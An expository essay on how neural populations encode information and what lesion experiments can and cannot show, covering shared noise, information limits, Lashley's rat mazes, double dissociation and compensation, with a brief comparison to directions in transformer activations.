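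If Lee and colleagues had tested only the target at the center and measured only where the eyes landed, they would have seen no effect. They might have concluded that the silenced neurons played no part in that saccade, even though these neurons were the most active before it. The lesion was informative because it tested how the neurons' contributions combine, rather than whether any particular neuron is necessary.

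The results rule out simple addition, but they don't establish that the brain computes an average. Averaging requires dividing by the total activity, and Goossens and Van Opstal (2005), in *Dynamic Ensemble Coding of Saccades in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, note that it isn't obvious how fixed connections to the brain stem could do this. In their model, each spike adds a small fixed movement, and the saccade ends once the colliculus has fired a set number of spikes. After part of the map is silenced, the rest takes longer to reach that number, which fits the slower saccades. Because the number of spikes is fixed, the sum of their movements is always the same multiple of the average, so the eyes land where averaging would put them.

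Goossens and Van Opstal tested the model by puffing air at monkeys' eyes, which made them blink and bent their saccades. With or without the blink, the number of spikes a neuron had fired so far closely tracked how far the eye had moved along the ideal straight path. *Instantaneous movement-unrelated midbrain activity modifies ongoing eye movements* reports that activity elsewhere in the colliculus altered tiny eye movements, and according to a reviewer's summary published with the study, nearby sites had stronger effects than distant ones. This is another difficulty for plain averaging, which predicts the opposite because distant sites encode movements that differ more from the one under way.

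### Noise that neurons share

The calculation about cell loss in the motor cortex also left out the fact that real neurons partly vary together. Georgopoulos and colleagues did not record their 475 neurons simultaneously, so they had to vary each neuron independently when they simulated variation from trial to trial. *Neural population coding* distinguishes this shared variation, called noise correlation, from signal correlation. Noise correlation is the tendency of two neurons to deviate from their averages together while the stimulus stays the same, and signal correlation is the similarity of their average responses across stimuli.

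If N neurons each have a variance of s² and every pair has a noise correlation of r, the variance of their mean is

s²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r]

Independent noise averages out as N grows, but shared noise doesn't, so the variance of the average can't fall below s²r. Suppose an animal relies on the average of 100 neurons and loses 50 of them. With independent noise, the variance doubles, from 0.01s² to 0.02s². With r = 0.1, it rises by about 8 percent, from 0.109s² to 0.118s². An experimenter who destroyed half of this pool and measured the animal's accuracy would probably find no change, even though no backup had switched on and every lost neuron had carried information.

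Measured correlations are about this size. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, asked why trained observers often detect subtle changes no better than single neurons do, even though pooling many neurons should remove most of the noise. They recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously and found an average correlation of 0.12. They called this weak, but showed that it can greatly limit what a pool can signal. By the formula above, a hundred such neurons are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and even an infinite number would be equivalent to only 8.3. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002), in *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals*, simulated realistic spike trains and found that weak correlation also limits how reliably a group's average rate can follow a changing signal.

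Shared noise also makes single neurons look more influential than they are. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* reports recordings from area MT, a motion-sensitive part of the visual cortex, while monkeys judged which way a stimulus was moving. The random variation in one neuron's firing was correlated with the monkey's choice, independently of the stimulus. A neuron can show this correlation without having much influence on the decision, because it shares noise with other neurons.

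Suppose a decision follows the average of N = 10,000 neurons, and the noise in any two of them has correlation r. One neuron's correlation with the average is √[1/N + (1 − 1/N)r], which is 0.01 if the noise is independent and 0.32 if r is 0.1. The neuron contributes one ten-thousandth of the average in both cases, but it predicts the choice much better in the second because it shares noise with thousands of others. Feedback from the decision to the sensory neurons could also make a neuron's activity correlate with the choice.

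### Which correlations do the damage

The variance formula applies to a simple average, but brains can combine neurons' responses in other ways. In the eight-neuron example, noise that adds the same amount to every neuron's response does not change the population vector, because the extra arrows point in all directions and cancel. *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* notes that correlations can raise, lower, or leave unchanged the information in a population, depending mainly on whether noise correlations and signal correlations have the same sign.

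Noise is harmful when it looks like a change in the signal. If the arm's direction turned slightly from 0 towards 90 degrees, the 90-degree neuron would fire a little more and the 270-degree neuron a little less, with the others changing in proportion. If noise produces the same pattern, with one extra spike per second from the 90-degree neuron and one fewer from the 270-degree neuron, the population vector turns by 5.7 degrees. It turns just as far with ten neurons for each direction if they all share this noise. No way of combining the neurons can correct the error, because their activity is the same as it would be for a different direction.

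Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, named these patterns differential correlations and argued that they alone limit the information in a large population. The standard measure here is linear Fisher information, which is high when a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can tell very similar stimuli apart. If I₀ is the information that the population would carry without differential correlations, and ε is their strength, the actual information is

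I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

The information I can't exceed 1/ε, however many neurons there are. Suppose each neuron adds one unit to I₀ and ε is 0.01, so the limit is 100 units. A hundred neurons carry 50 units and fifty carry 33, so losing half of them removes a third of the information. A thousand neurons carry 91 units and five hundred carry 83, so losing half removes 8 percent. Losing the same fraction of neurons therefore removes a much smaller share of the information when the population is already near the limit.

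The claim that only differential correlations limit information needs qualification. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* points out that the 2014 proof covered only certain patterns of noise. In general, information can be bounded without differential correlations in the original sense. But when researchers observe samples of increasing size from one fixed population, which is close to what they do in experiments, information is bounded exactly when differential correlations are present.

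Differential correlations arise naturally when a large population gets its input from a smaller one. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains that the brain can't have more information than it receives, and that noise in the input travels along the same pathways as the signal. A million neurons that get their input from a thousand must therefore be highly redundant.

These correlations are hard to measure directly because other kinds of shared noise usually mask them. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* instead examined how information grows with the number of neurons. The researchers recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the visual cortex of awake mice watching moving gratings, and found that noise correlations already reduced the information in groups of this size. They interpret the way information grew as a sign that it has a ceiling.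 This is less certain than measuring the ceiling itself, because it requires extending a curve from hundreds of neurons to a whole visual cortex.

Shared noise can even reverse a ranking of neural populations based on their single neurons. *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual motion perception* compares neurons whose responses weaken when a moving stimulus gets large with neurons whose responses don't. For large stimuli, the neurons without this suppression were individually more informative, but their correlations limited them more as a population. The evidence for the population effect is weaker, because the difference in differential correlations between the groups had a p-value of 0.08, above the conventional cutoff of 0.05.

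### Mixed selectivity, and information the brain may not use

The motor-cortex neurons are loosely tuned, but each has a preferred direction. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and flexible behavior, instead respond to combinations of variables. Because of this mixed selectivity, a population can carry information about a variable even when none of its neurons seems to respond to it.

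Suppose an animal sees a red or green cue and has to follow rule 1 or rule 2. One neuron fires for red with rule 1 and for green with rule 2. Another fires for rule 1, whatever the color. Each fires on half of the red trials and half of the green ones, so neither indicates the color by itself. But the cue is red when both fire or both are silent, and green when only one fires, so the information about color is pure synergy in the previous section's terms.

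*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues in which task variables could still be decoded from prefrontal activity after the analysis excluded the individually selective neurons. A search for neurons that respond to one variable at a time would have missed this information.

Mixed selectivity doesn't make a code robust, however. In the example, losing either neuron destroys all the information about color, whereas the population vector hardly changes when it loses one neuron out of eighty. Whether a population code survives damage depends on how much its neurons' tuning overlaps and how the rest of the brain combines their activity.

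The example also shows why decoding information from neural activity does little to show that the brain uses it. A researcher's program can identify the color by checking whether the two neurons agree, but a downstream neuron that only adds up its inputs can't, because any weighted sum of the two has the same average for red as for green.

Hu and colleagues argue that one common mistake in studying both brains and artificial networks is to infer that information is used because it can be decoded. They cite work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized the object. They also cite studies in which language models encoded linguistic properties their task didn't require, and a decoder's accuracy didn't reliably track how much the model depended on the information.

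The best way to find out whether the brain uses information that can be decoded from it is to change that information and see whether behavior changes. *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions* (Westlin, Theriault and colleagues, 2023) describes one such experiment. Touch can be decoded from activity patterns in the visual cortex, which even distinguish the index finger from the little finger. But when researchers disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses while people read Braille by touch, only those who had spent a long period blindfolded did worse. This suggests that the blindfolded readers used touch signals in the visual cortex, but there was no sign that the others did.

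### Citing the population as the cause

Population coding changed what neuroscientists cite as the cause of a movement. They may say the arm went right because the population vector pointed right, whereas an earlier explanation might have named a particular neuron. The vector is a population variable, a quantity computed from the activity of many units.

Philosophers can defend this kind of move by appealing to proportionality, the principle that a cause should be specific enough to make the difference to the effect, but no more specific. Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. It pecks at a scarlet triangle, but it would have pecked at a crimson one too, so it is better to say that the triangle's redness caused the peck than that its scarletness did.

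The eight firing rates in the motor-cortex example can vary in eight independent ways, but the population vector depends on only two combinations of them. The rates can therefore change in six independent ways without changing the vector's direction or length. For example, every neuron could fire five more spikes per second. If the movement depends only on the vector, then citing the exact rates as its cause is too specific, like citing scarlet when any shade of red would have had the same effect. Citing one neuron's rate would leave out most of what affects the movement.

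A decoder can't show whether the movement depends only on the vector. To test this, researchers would have to change the neurons' rates while holding the vector constant and check whether the movement stays the same. They would also have to turn the vector by the same angle using different sets of neurons and check whether the arm turns by the same amount each time.

Total cholesterol is a well-known variable that fails the second test. It is the sum of several types with different effects on the heart, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type increases. If a population vector failed in the same way, it would be a convenient summary of the neurons' activity but a poor choice of cause.

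A population variable can also track a process that is hard to see in single neurons. In *Mental rotation of the neuronal population vector* (1989), researchers trained a monkey to move its arm 90 degrees counterclockwise from the direction of a light. Before the arm moved, the population vector turned gradually from the direction of the light to the direction of the movement, at an average of 732 degrees per second, or about an eighth of a second for a quarter turn. The researchers had predicted this rotation from the hypothesis that the monkey solves the task by turning an imagined movement, so the result supports that hypothesis. But they did not interfere with the rotation, so it could still be a by-product of a computation elsewhere.

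### Does a population variable explain anything?

Critics can object that population variables describe the brain without giving a mechanism. The proof in the 1988 paper strengthens this objection. It shows that the population vector must point in the direction of movement if the neurons have symmetric tuning and their preferred directions cover space evenly. This would also hold for neurons that receive a copy of the motor command and have no effect on the arm. The vector's accuracy is therefore evidence about how the neurons are tuned, but only weak evidence that they cause the movement.

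Georgopoulos and colleagues suggest a mechanism. A single neuron in the motor cortex commonly connects, probably with different strengths, to several pools of motor neurons that drive different muscles. The neuron's preferred direction may then be the direction in which its group of muscles is most active. On this view, the neurons' contributions add up in the arm as many muscle groups pull on it at once, so no part of the brain has to compute the population vector. The paper presents the vector as a way to describe and visualize this process.

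For saccades, the account is more complete. Goossens and Van Opstal fed recorded spikes from 139 neurons into a model of the brain stem that added up their contributions, and the model produced realistic eye movements. They specify the variable, the rule that combines the neurons, and the circuit that acts on the result, which is most of what the critics ask for. The objection was also useful, since they looked for another model partly because averaging lacked a plausible circuit.

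Another reply is that a population description can hold for many brains when a description of single locations doesn't. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, represent each pattern of brain activity as a point in a space with one axis per small location in the cortex. The same location can respond differently in two people, but the distances between the points are highly similar across people. So a film scene and a photograph that produce similar patterns in one brain tend to do so in another. Haxby and colleagues therefore rotate each person's space until the points line up, and they conclude that brains share the information and not the tuning of local features.

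This supports looking for generalizations at the population level, but it is evidence about representation, and two brains could share a geometry that neither uses. Any rotation of the shared space's axes also leaves the distances unchanged, so the geometry doesn't determine which axis is the variable that matters.

### Weak signals everywhere, or a few strong neurons

Westlin and colleagues go further than population coding in one region. They argue that a mental event, such as an instance of fear, comes from activity across the whole brain, and that different patterns can produce the same kind of event. They also argue that the signals are weak and interact nonlinearly, so a signal that has little effect alone may have a strong effect in combination with others. In their view, studies find small "islands" of activity partly because they collect too little data from each person to detect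 anything weaker.

Their best evidence is a brain-imaging study in which people distinguished letters from numbers. With data from 25 trials, activity increased significantly in about 20 percent of the brain's voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. With 500 trials, the figure was about 72 percent. It rose to an average of 96 percent when the researchers also stopped assuming that the response had the same shape everywhere.

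This shows that the islands depended on the amount of data and on the analysis, but not that 96 percent of the brain helps people recognize letters. With enough trials, a very small change becomes statistically significant, and a task can activate a region that doesn't contribute to the answer. Westlin and colleagues note that critics raise the second point, and reply that lesions aren't a gold standard either, because a lesion can cut fibers that merely pass through an area, and because it shows what the brain can do without the area rather than what the area does in an intact brain. Both replies are fair, but they only weaken the evidence for a local cause and don't provide evidence for a global one.

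Their proposal is also harder to test than the work on saccades. A specific rule, such as averaging, predicts where the eyes will land after a particular lesion, but "many weak, nonlinearly interacting signals" fits almost any lesion result until someone specifies the interactions. Weak individual effects aren't evidence of nonlinearity, since the effects in the hundred-component network are also weak individually and strong together, even though they are additive. Westlin and colleagues do recommend designs that could reveal whole-brain effects and still detect localization if it exists.

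Other neuroscientists have defended explanations at the level of single neurons, at least for some functions. Horace Barlow was an early and influential defender of the idea that highly selective neurons underlie perception. Single neurons can match the sensitivity of trained observers, which is the puzzle Zohary and colleagues started from. Hu and colleagues cite studies that damaged, inactivated or stimulated brain tissue and showed that face-selective neurons are causally involved in perceiving faces. Cells with such specific responses and effects are hard to describe as small contributors to a signal carried by thousands of neurons.

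The match in sensitivity is the weaker argument. If shared noise keeps a large pool from doing much better than one neuron, an animal that relies on the whole pool will perform about as well as its good neurons do individually. The studies of face cells are stronger evidence because they involve interventions, but these typically act on many cells at once, so they can't show that one cell is enough.

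Georgopoulos and colleagues suggest a reasonable way to decide whether to explain behavior by single cells or by populations. If the properties of single cells can account for what an animal does, no further principle is needed. They think this is probably true of locating a touch on the skin, where the active cells are those that respond to that part of the body. Judging the strength of a vibration requires more, because one type of nerve fiber in the skin carries information about a vibration's frequency but not its intensity. People still judge intensity well, and research has traced this ability to the whole population of active fibers.

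### Directions in artificial networks

The counterpart of a population variable in an artificial network is a direction in activity space. The activity of a layer with a thousand units is a point in a space with a thousand axes, one for each unit. A direction in that space assigns a weight to every unit. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding the results gives the point's position along that direction. Each component of the population vector is also a weighted sum of activities.

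In a transformer, the margin depends on how far the final residual stream, once rescaled, lies along one direction. An interpretability researcher can look up this direction in the network's weights, whereas Lee and colleagues had to use the errors of impaired animals to infer how the colliculus is read out.

It is harder to know which directions matter inside the network, because every later head and MLP reads the stream through its own weights. Researchers can train a decoder to find a direction that predicts some property of the text, but this only shows that the information is decodable. To test whether the network uses it, they can push the activity along that direction and see whether the output changes as predicted. Hu and colleagues cite work that steers models' behavior this way. As in the brain, the population isn't automatically the right level of analysis. Hu and colleagues cite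 studies of image models in which a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance, but also work in which manipulating single interpretable units changed the model's behavior.

Even when a direction passes the test, it may not be the only good choice. Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Hu and colleagues report that this decomposition isn't unique, because autoencoders trained independently on the same activity can produce different individual directions that occupy the same subspaces. Similarly, the axes of Haxby's shared space can rotate while the distances stay the same. Proportionality may then favor citing the whole subspace as the cause, provided that changes within it alter the output and changes outside it don't.

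## What lesion experiments show when nothing changes

Lee and colleagues could predict what a lesion in the superior colliculus would do because other researchers had already mapped it. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist who began removing parts of rats' brains around 1917, had no such map and could not record from single cortical neurons. He had to infer what the tissue did from how rats behaved without it.

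### Lashley's rats

Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that he couldn't find the specialized nerve cells that many psychologists of the time thought produced a habit by connecting the sense organs to the muscles. If a habit depended on such a connection, cutting it should abolish the habit. But cuts between cortical areas rarely produced any symptoms, and the most capable rat he had studied had a cut running the length of each hemisphere. Small lesions had no effect or a brief one. Larger lesions impaired many habits, and the severity depended on how much cortex he had removed but, within wide limits, not on its location.

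Lashley took the effect of lesion size as evidence of mass action. He also argued for equipotentiality, the idea that equal amounts of tissue in different places contribute equally, so one part can stand in for another.

Lashley saw that the cells specialized for a habit might be scattered evenly through the cortex, or that there might be no specialized cells at all. He then argued that memory could only be a property of the total mass of tissue, but this doesn't follow. In the hundred-component network, the damage also depends on how many supporting components are lost, even though every component makes its own fixed contribution.

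Lashley and Wiley's *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (1933) reported a much larger experiment, with 127 rats that had cortical lesions and 60 intact rats. Each rat learned one of four mazes, with 4, 8, 12 or 16 dead ends, and nearly all then learned a fifth maze with 8. Training stopped when a rat made ten runs in a row without an error, or after 150 trials (100 in the fifth maze). Electrical contacts in the floor counted the errors. The researchers reconstructed each lesion from brain sections without knowing how the rat had scored.

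| Cortex destroyed | Average errors in the fifth maze |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |
| 50% or more | 950 |

The last two averages come from few animals. This larger sample showed no threshold below which lesions did little harm, although earlier data had suggested one at 15 to 20 percent of the cortex. The best-fitting curve was E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698L), where E is the number of errors and L is the percentage of cortex destroyed. On this curve, errors double with every additional 10 percent destroyed.

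The curve also helps explain why small lesions so often seem harmless. Destroying 1 percent of the cortex would add only about three errors, but the scores of intact rats had a standard deviation of 49. By a standard power calculation, a researcher would need roughly five thousand rats in each group to detect that difference reliably.

The evidence on whether a lesion's location mattered was weaker. Lashley and Wiley selected rats whose lesions lay mainly in one area and averaged about 16 percent of the cortex. Rats with damage to the motor, touch and visual areas made an average of 154, 173 and 157 errors, but those with damage to the auditory area made only 92. Each group had only 11 to 14 rats. Lashley and Wiley thought the difference was probably real, but they called their data inconclusive on whether the areas are exactly equivalent.

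### One maze, several senses

A rat in a maze can use more than one kind of cue. Hunter (1929) objected that stimuli from the maze and its surroundings may make up for the sensations that a lesion removes. *A Further Consideration of the Sensory Control of the Maze Habit* (Hunter, 1930) concluded that even blind rats rely partly on stimuli specific to each segment of a maze they have mastered.

A cortex made entirely of specialized areas could produce Lashley's results. Suppose a rat uses four senses, each of which depends on its own quarter of the cortex and supplies a quarter of the guidance the rat needs. A lesion that destroys 10 percent of the cortex then removes 10 percent of that guidance, whichever area it falls in. The amount of damage therefore predicts the deficit regardless of location, even though no area can take over another's function. *Non-Equipotential Cortical Function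 in Maze Learning* (Pickett, 1952) points out that equipotentiality rests on the assumption that the sensory areas have no critical sensory function in the maze habit.

Experiments on blind rats can test the objection that the visual cortex helps rats in mazes only by processing sight. If that were true, removing the visual cortex from a blind rat should not make it perform any worse. Lashley and Wiley replied that depriving rats of a sense had only a slight effect on maze learning compared with damaging the cortical area for that sense. A later paper, *Radial maze performance in the rat following lesions of posterior neocortex*, supports them. Rats without eyes did slightly worse than normal rats, but rats that had lost both their eyes and their visual cortex had a massive deficit. The visual cortex therefore contributes something besides sight, which rules out the simplest form of the objection,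 but other areas may still be unable to make the same contribution.

Evidence that some areas matter more than others came partly from Lashley's own records. He had claimed that lesions smaller than 10 percent of the cortex never caused a significant loss of a maze habit, and that those smaller than 15 percent rarely disturbed it seriously. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalyzed the data by location. Among rats with lesions of 11.6 to 14.9 percent, those with damage towards the back of the cortex, in the parietal and occipital regions, made significantly more errors after surgery, while those with little or no damage there did not. Size still mattered, because lesions of less than 5 percent in the same region had no effect.

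The group that showed no deficit contained only four rats, so a real deficit could easily have gone undetected. Thomas and Weir therefore ran a new experiment with Lashley's maze, reported in *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex* (1975). Parietal lesions of 5 to 10 percent impaired the rats' memory of the maze, but lesions of similar size at the front tip of the brain didn't. These groups were also small, with six and five rats, but the researchers had chosen the lesion sites in advance.

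A weaker form of Lashley's view still holds. Running a maze depends on a large part of the cortex, and more damage generally does more harm, but the areas aren't interchangeable. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) reports that by 1950 Lashley himself described memories as distributed within functional areas of the cortex.

Mass action doesn't hold for every task. Lashley and Wiley listed 22 earlier correlations between lesion size and performance, of which 13 were above 0.5 and six were below 0.1. Mass action also doesn't predict well how an individual rat will do. In the fifth maze, a rat that had lost 42 percent of its cortex made 1,144 errors, while one that had lost 44 percent made 99. Lashley and Wiley considered whether different rats solve the maze with different parts of the brain, which would be solution degeneracy, but they found no direct evidence for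 it.

### The argument from a missing effect

Their list includes an example of how a missing effect can mislead. Rats that learned to tell light from dark before their visual cortex was damaged lost more of the habit when the lesion was larger (a correlation of 0.72). But among rats that first learned the task after the operation, lesion size made almost no difference (0.08), and they did no worse than intact rats. The first test shows that the visual cortex normally plays a part in telling light from dark, but an experimenter who ran only the second might conclude that it plays none.

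The mistaken conclusion comes from an argument with two premises:

1. If a part contributes to a function, removing it changes the measured performance.
2. Removing this part did not change the measured performance.
3. Therefore, the part does not contribute to the function.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is often false.

One reason a lesion may change nothing is that the system has spare capacity, like the surplus supporters in the hundred-component network. Parkinson's disease may be an example in the brain. Neurons in the substantia nigra, which supply dopamine to the striatum, a region involved in movement, gradually die. Patients usually notice no movement problems until many of these neurons have died.

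It is uncertain how many neurons in the substantia nigra die before the symptoms of Parkinson's disease appear. Fearnley and Lees (1991), in *Ageing and Parkinson's Disease*, counted neurons in brains after death and extrapolated back to the onset of symptoms. They estimated that patients had lost about half the neurons in the part of the substantia nigra they examined, and about two thirds in its worst-affected region. Cheng, Ulane and Burke (2010), in *Clinical Progression in Parkinson Disease and the Neurobiology of Axons*, put the loss closer to 30 percent after allowing for normal aging, though they estimated that 50 to 60 percent of the neurons' endings in the striatum had gone. The often-quoted figure of 80 percent refers to the loss of dopamine in the striatum, not of cells.

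Nobody can count dopamine neurons in a living patient, so all the estimates depend on extrapolation, on which region the researchers count, and on when a patient notices symptoms. The estimates also don't explain why the symptoms come late. The brain may have started with more dopamine neurons than it needed, or the surviving neurons may have released more dopamine as others died.

The second possibility is compensation, in which other parts offset the loss. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, notes that the first symptom of a slow-growing brain tumor is often a seizure rather than a cognitive deficit, even when the tumor is several centimeters across. Functions can shift to other tissue as the tumor grows, and patients may largely keep those functions even after surgeons remove it. The absence of a deficit after surgery therefore doesn't show that the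 removed tissue never contributed.

The measure may also miss the lesion's effect. Lashley observed that a rat with an injured cerebellum may roll through a maze but still follow the correct path. Counting wrong turns would reveal no effect, although the rat's movement had obviously changed.

Finally, a lesion may change nothing because the task doesn't require the damaged part. Lashley also trained rats to open a box by stepping on two platforms in turn, and no cortical lesion affected how well they learned to do this. If he had used only this task, he might have concluded that the cortex plays no role in learning. Mazes have the opposite problem, because they require so many abilities that damage almost anywhere can impair performance. In notes that *The Influence of "Background Theories"* quotes, Lashley called the maze habit "an extremely complex thing".

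If a lesion has no effect, that is evidence that the lesioned part does not contribute, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the experiment would miss a part that does. Suppose a part has a 50 percent chance of contributing, and the experiment would miss 60 percent of contributing parts. Finding no effect then lowers the probability that the part contributes to only 37.5 percent. If the experiment would miss just 5 percent of contributing parts, the probability falls to about 5 percent. Experimenters can therefore strengthen the case against a contribution by showing that their lesion, task and measure would have revealed one.

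### Silencing an area that predicts decisions

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) took some of these precautions in *Dissociated Functional Significance of Decision-Related Activity in the Primate Dorsal Stream*. Their monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving and answered with an eye movement. Many neurons in LIP, an area of the parietal cortex, gradually change their firing as a monkey gathers evidence, and their activity predicts its choice, so many researchers thought that LIP helped to form the decision.

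When Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug, the monkeys judged the motion about as accurately as before. Silencing the motion area MT made them much worse, so the task could reveal a deficit. The drug was also working in LIP, because it biased the monkeys' choices in another task where they could look at either of two targets.

These controls make it unlikely that the drug was ineffective or the measure very insensitive, but other researchers have challenged the result in two ways. In *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, Zhou and Freedman (2019) argued that the experiment had tested LIP's role in choosing where to look rather than in judging the stimulus. They found that silencing LIP impaired decisions most when the part of the visual field covered by the silenced neurons contained the stimulus rather than the eye-movement targets.

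Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in Decision-Making Induced by Parietal Cortex Inactivation Are Compensated at Two Timescales*, found evidence of compensation after silencing LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. The silencing clearly biased the animals' decisions, but the bias faded within a session and over later sessions, even though the neurons were still silent. Averaging over many trials could easily hide such a bias.

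Katz and colleagues still showed that monkeys can judge motion accurately with LIP silenced, at least under the conditions they tested. This is a strong reason not to infer that an area is necessary for a choice just because its activity predicts that choice. But the later experiments make it hard to conclude that LIP has no part in such decisions.

### From an effect to a location

The opposite mistake is to infer that the brain produces a behavior in a particular part because damage to that part abolishes the behavior. This inference is hard to check in a brain because nobody knows the full design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) checked it on the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip whose design is known down to the individual transistor.

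"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated the MOS 6502 chip and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviors. The study removed each of the 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

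Some transistors were therefore necessary for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other games. The chip's transistors form circuits that any program can use for basic operations, such as adding binary digits. A transistor looks specific to one game if that game needs its circuit and the others don't. The usual reasoning would treat such transistors as the site of *Donkey Kong* in the chip, although the chip has no such site.

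Many lesions in the simulation also had no effect. Some of the 1,565 transistors involved presumably serve operations that none of the three games needed in order to start. The chip is a poor guide to how often this happens in brains, because nearly half of its transistors were individually essential, whereas animals can lose many neurons without any obvious change. It is more useful as a test of the method, because the researchers had complete data and still couldn't work out the design from the lesions. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* takes the study to mean that neuroscientists need to work harder on finding better models, not just on collecting better data.

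Clinicians had reached a similar conclusion from patients. According to Frisch, Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who treated brain-injured soldiers during the First World War, argued that localizing a clinical sign isn't the same as localizing a function. A patient who can't name a picture may still use the word for it in conversation, so the lesion can't simply have destroyed the place where the brain keeps the word.

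### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists often use double dissociation to strengthen inferences from lesions. Suppose a patient fails task 1 but passes task 2. The lesion may have damaged something that only task 1 needs, or task 1 may just be harder. If another patient with a different lesion passes task 1 and fails task 2, difficulty alone can't explain both results.

For example, suppose both tasks draw on a single resource of 100 units, and task 1 needs 60 and task 2 needs 40. A patient with 50 units left fails task 1 and passes task 2. But no amount of damage to this resource can make a patient pass task 1 and fail task 2, because anyone with the 60 units for task 1 has enough for task 2.

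The patient H.M. could no longer form lasting new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, but he could still repeat a short list of digits. Another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits, but his long-term learning was normal. Together, these cases are strong evidence that the two abilities don't depend on a single resource.

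A double dissociation also helps to interpret a lesion's lack of effect on a task. If one lesion impairs only task 1 and another impairs only task 2, the first lesion must have done some damage, and task 2 must be sensitive enough to reveal the effect of the second. Thomas and Weir used only one maze, so they did not show a double dissociation. They would also have needed a task that rats failed after damage to the front tip of the brain but not after parietal damage.

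A double dissociation can't identify the function of either site. In Jonas and Kording's chip, disabling one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and disabling another stops only *Space Invaders*. This is a perfect double dissociation, although neither transistor is specialized for a game. *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports a similar result in an artificial network that read words by way of their meaning. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set did the reverse, even though the network used both sets for both kinds of word.

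The method also cannot detect a part whose loss causes no deficit on any of the tasks, which may happen when another part takes over its function.

### No necessary and sufficient area

Some brain mappers once hoped to solve these problems by combining lesion studies with brain imaging, a plan described in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018). Lesions would identify the areas necessary for a function, imaging would identify the areas sufficient for it, and together they would reveal the areas that are both.

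Degeneracy undermined this plan, because if different neural systems can produce the same behavior, "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for a given function. Suppose people can recall a pair of words using either areas A and B together or areas C and D together. Damage to any one area doesn't impair recall because the other system still works, so no single area is necessary. Nor is any single area sufficient, since each system needs both of its areas. Scans of many people may show activity in all four areas, even if each person used only two.

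Genon and colleagues give a real example of alternative strategies. A person can remember two items by merging them into one, or by keeping them separate and retrieving the link between them. The second strategy is more likely to recruit the hippocampus, so a researcher may or may not find that the hippocampus matters for recalling pairs, depending on which strategy the participants use.

Degeneracy casts doubt on whether a brain area is necessary for a function, because there may be more than one way to perform it. Genon and colleagues also describe a general principle that no brain region is sufficient by itself for any mental capacity, because every region relies on information from others. An area could therefore fail to be sufficient even if there were only one way to perform the function.

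That threat doesn't always apply. H.M. never regained the ability to form lasting memories of events, so no other system in his brain could take over from the tissue he had lost. Whether a region is necessary also depends on how researchers define the function. The hippocampus may be unnecessary for recalling a pair of words if any method counts, but necessary for recalling them through the link between separate items.

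Area A in the four-area example can be a cause without being necessary, like the first gunman's shot. A researcher would have to find out which system was active to explain how someone recalled the words. A lesion would abolish recall only if it damaged at least one area in each system, so removing A and C would be enough, but removing A and B would not.

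## Compensation: a reserve that switches on or a balance already present

If someone loses areas A and B and still recalls the words through C and D, then C and D have compensated for the loss. People use "compensation" for at least three processes. A brain may slowly relearn a function by changing its connections. It may switch to a spare mechanism that did little before the damage. Or the intact parts may follow the same rules as before and behave differently only because their input has changed.

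All three can preserve the same performance, but they have different implications for explaining the undamaged system. An explanation of the normal case can leave out a spare mechanism, because it played little part in the behavior before the lesion, but has to include an intact part with a fixed response, because that part already contributed to the behavior.

### Recovery over days and months

*Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes a slow recovery in adult songbirds. Permanently muting a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a brain region that helps control song, severely disrupted the birds' songs for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang much as they had before, even though some activity in HVC was still abnormal.

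Recovery can also mean that the lost part mattered less than it seemed to. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how Bence Ölveczky's group discovered this by chance. The researchers had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When they temporarily shut off part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer do it. One injection accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex, so the researchers destroyed that part permanently with a toxin. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly. It hadn't performed the task since the damage, so it couldn't have relearned it through practice.

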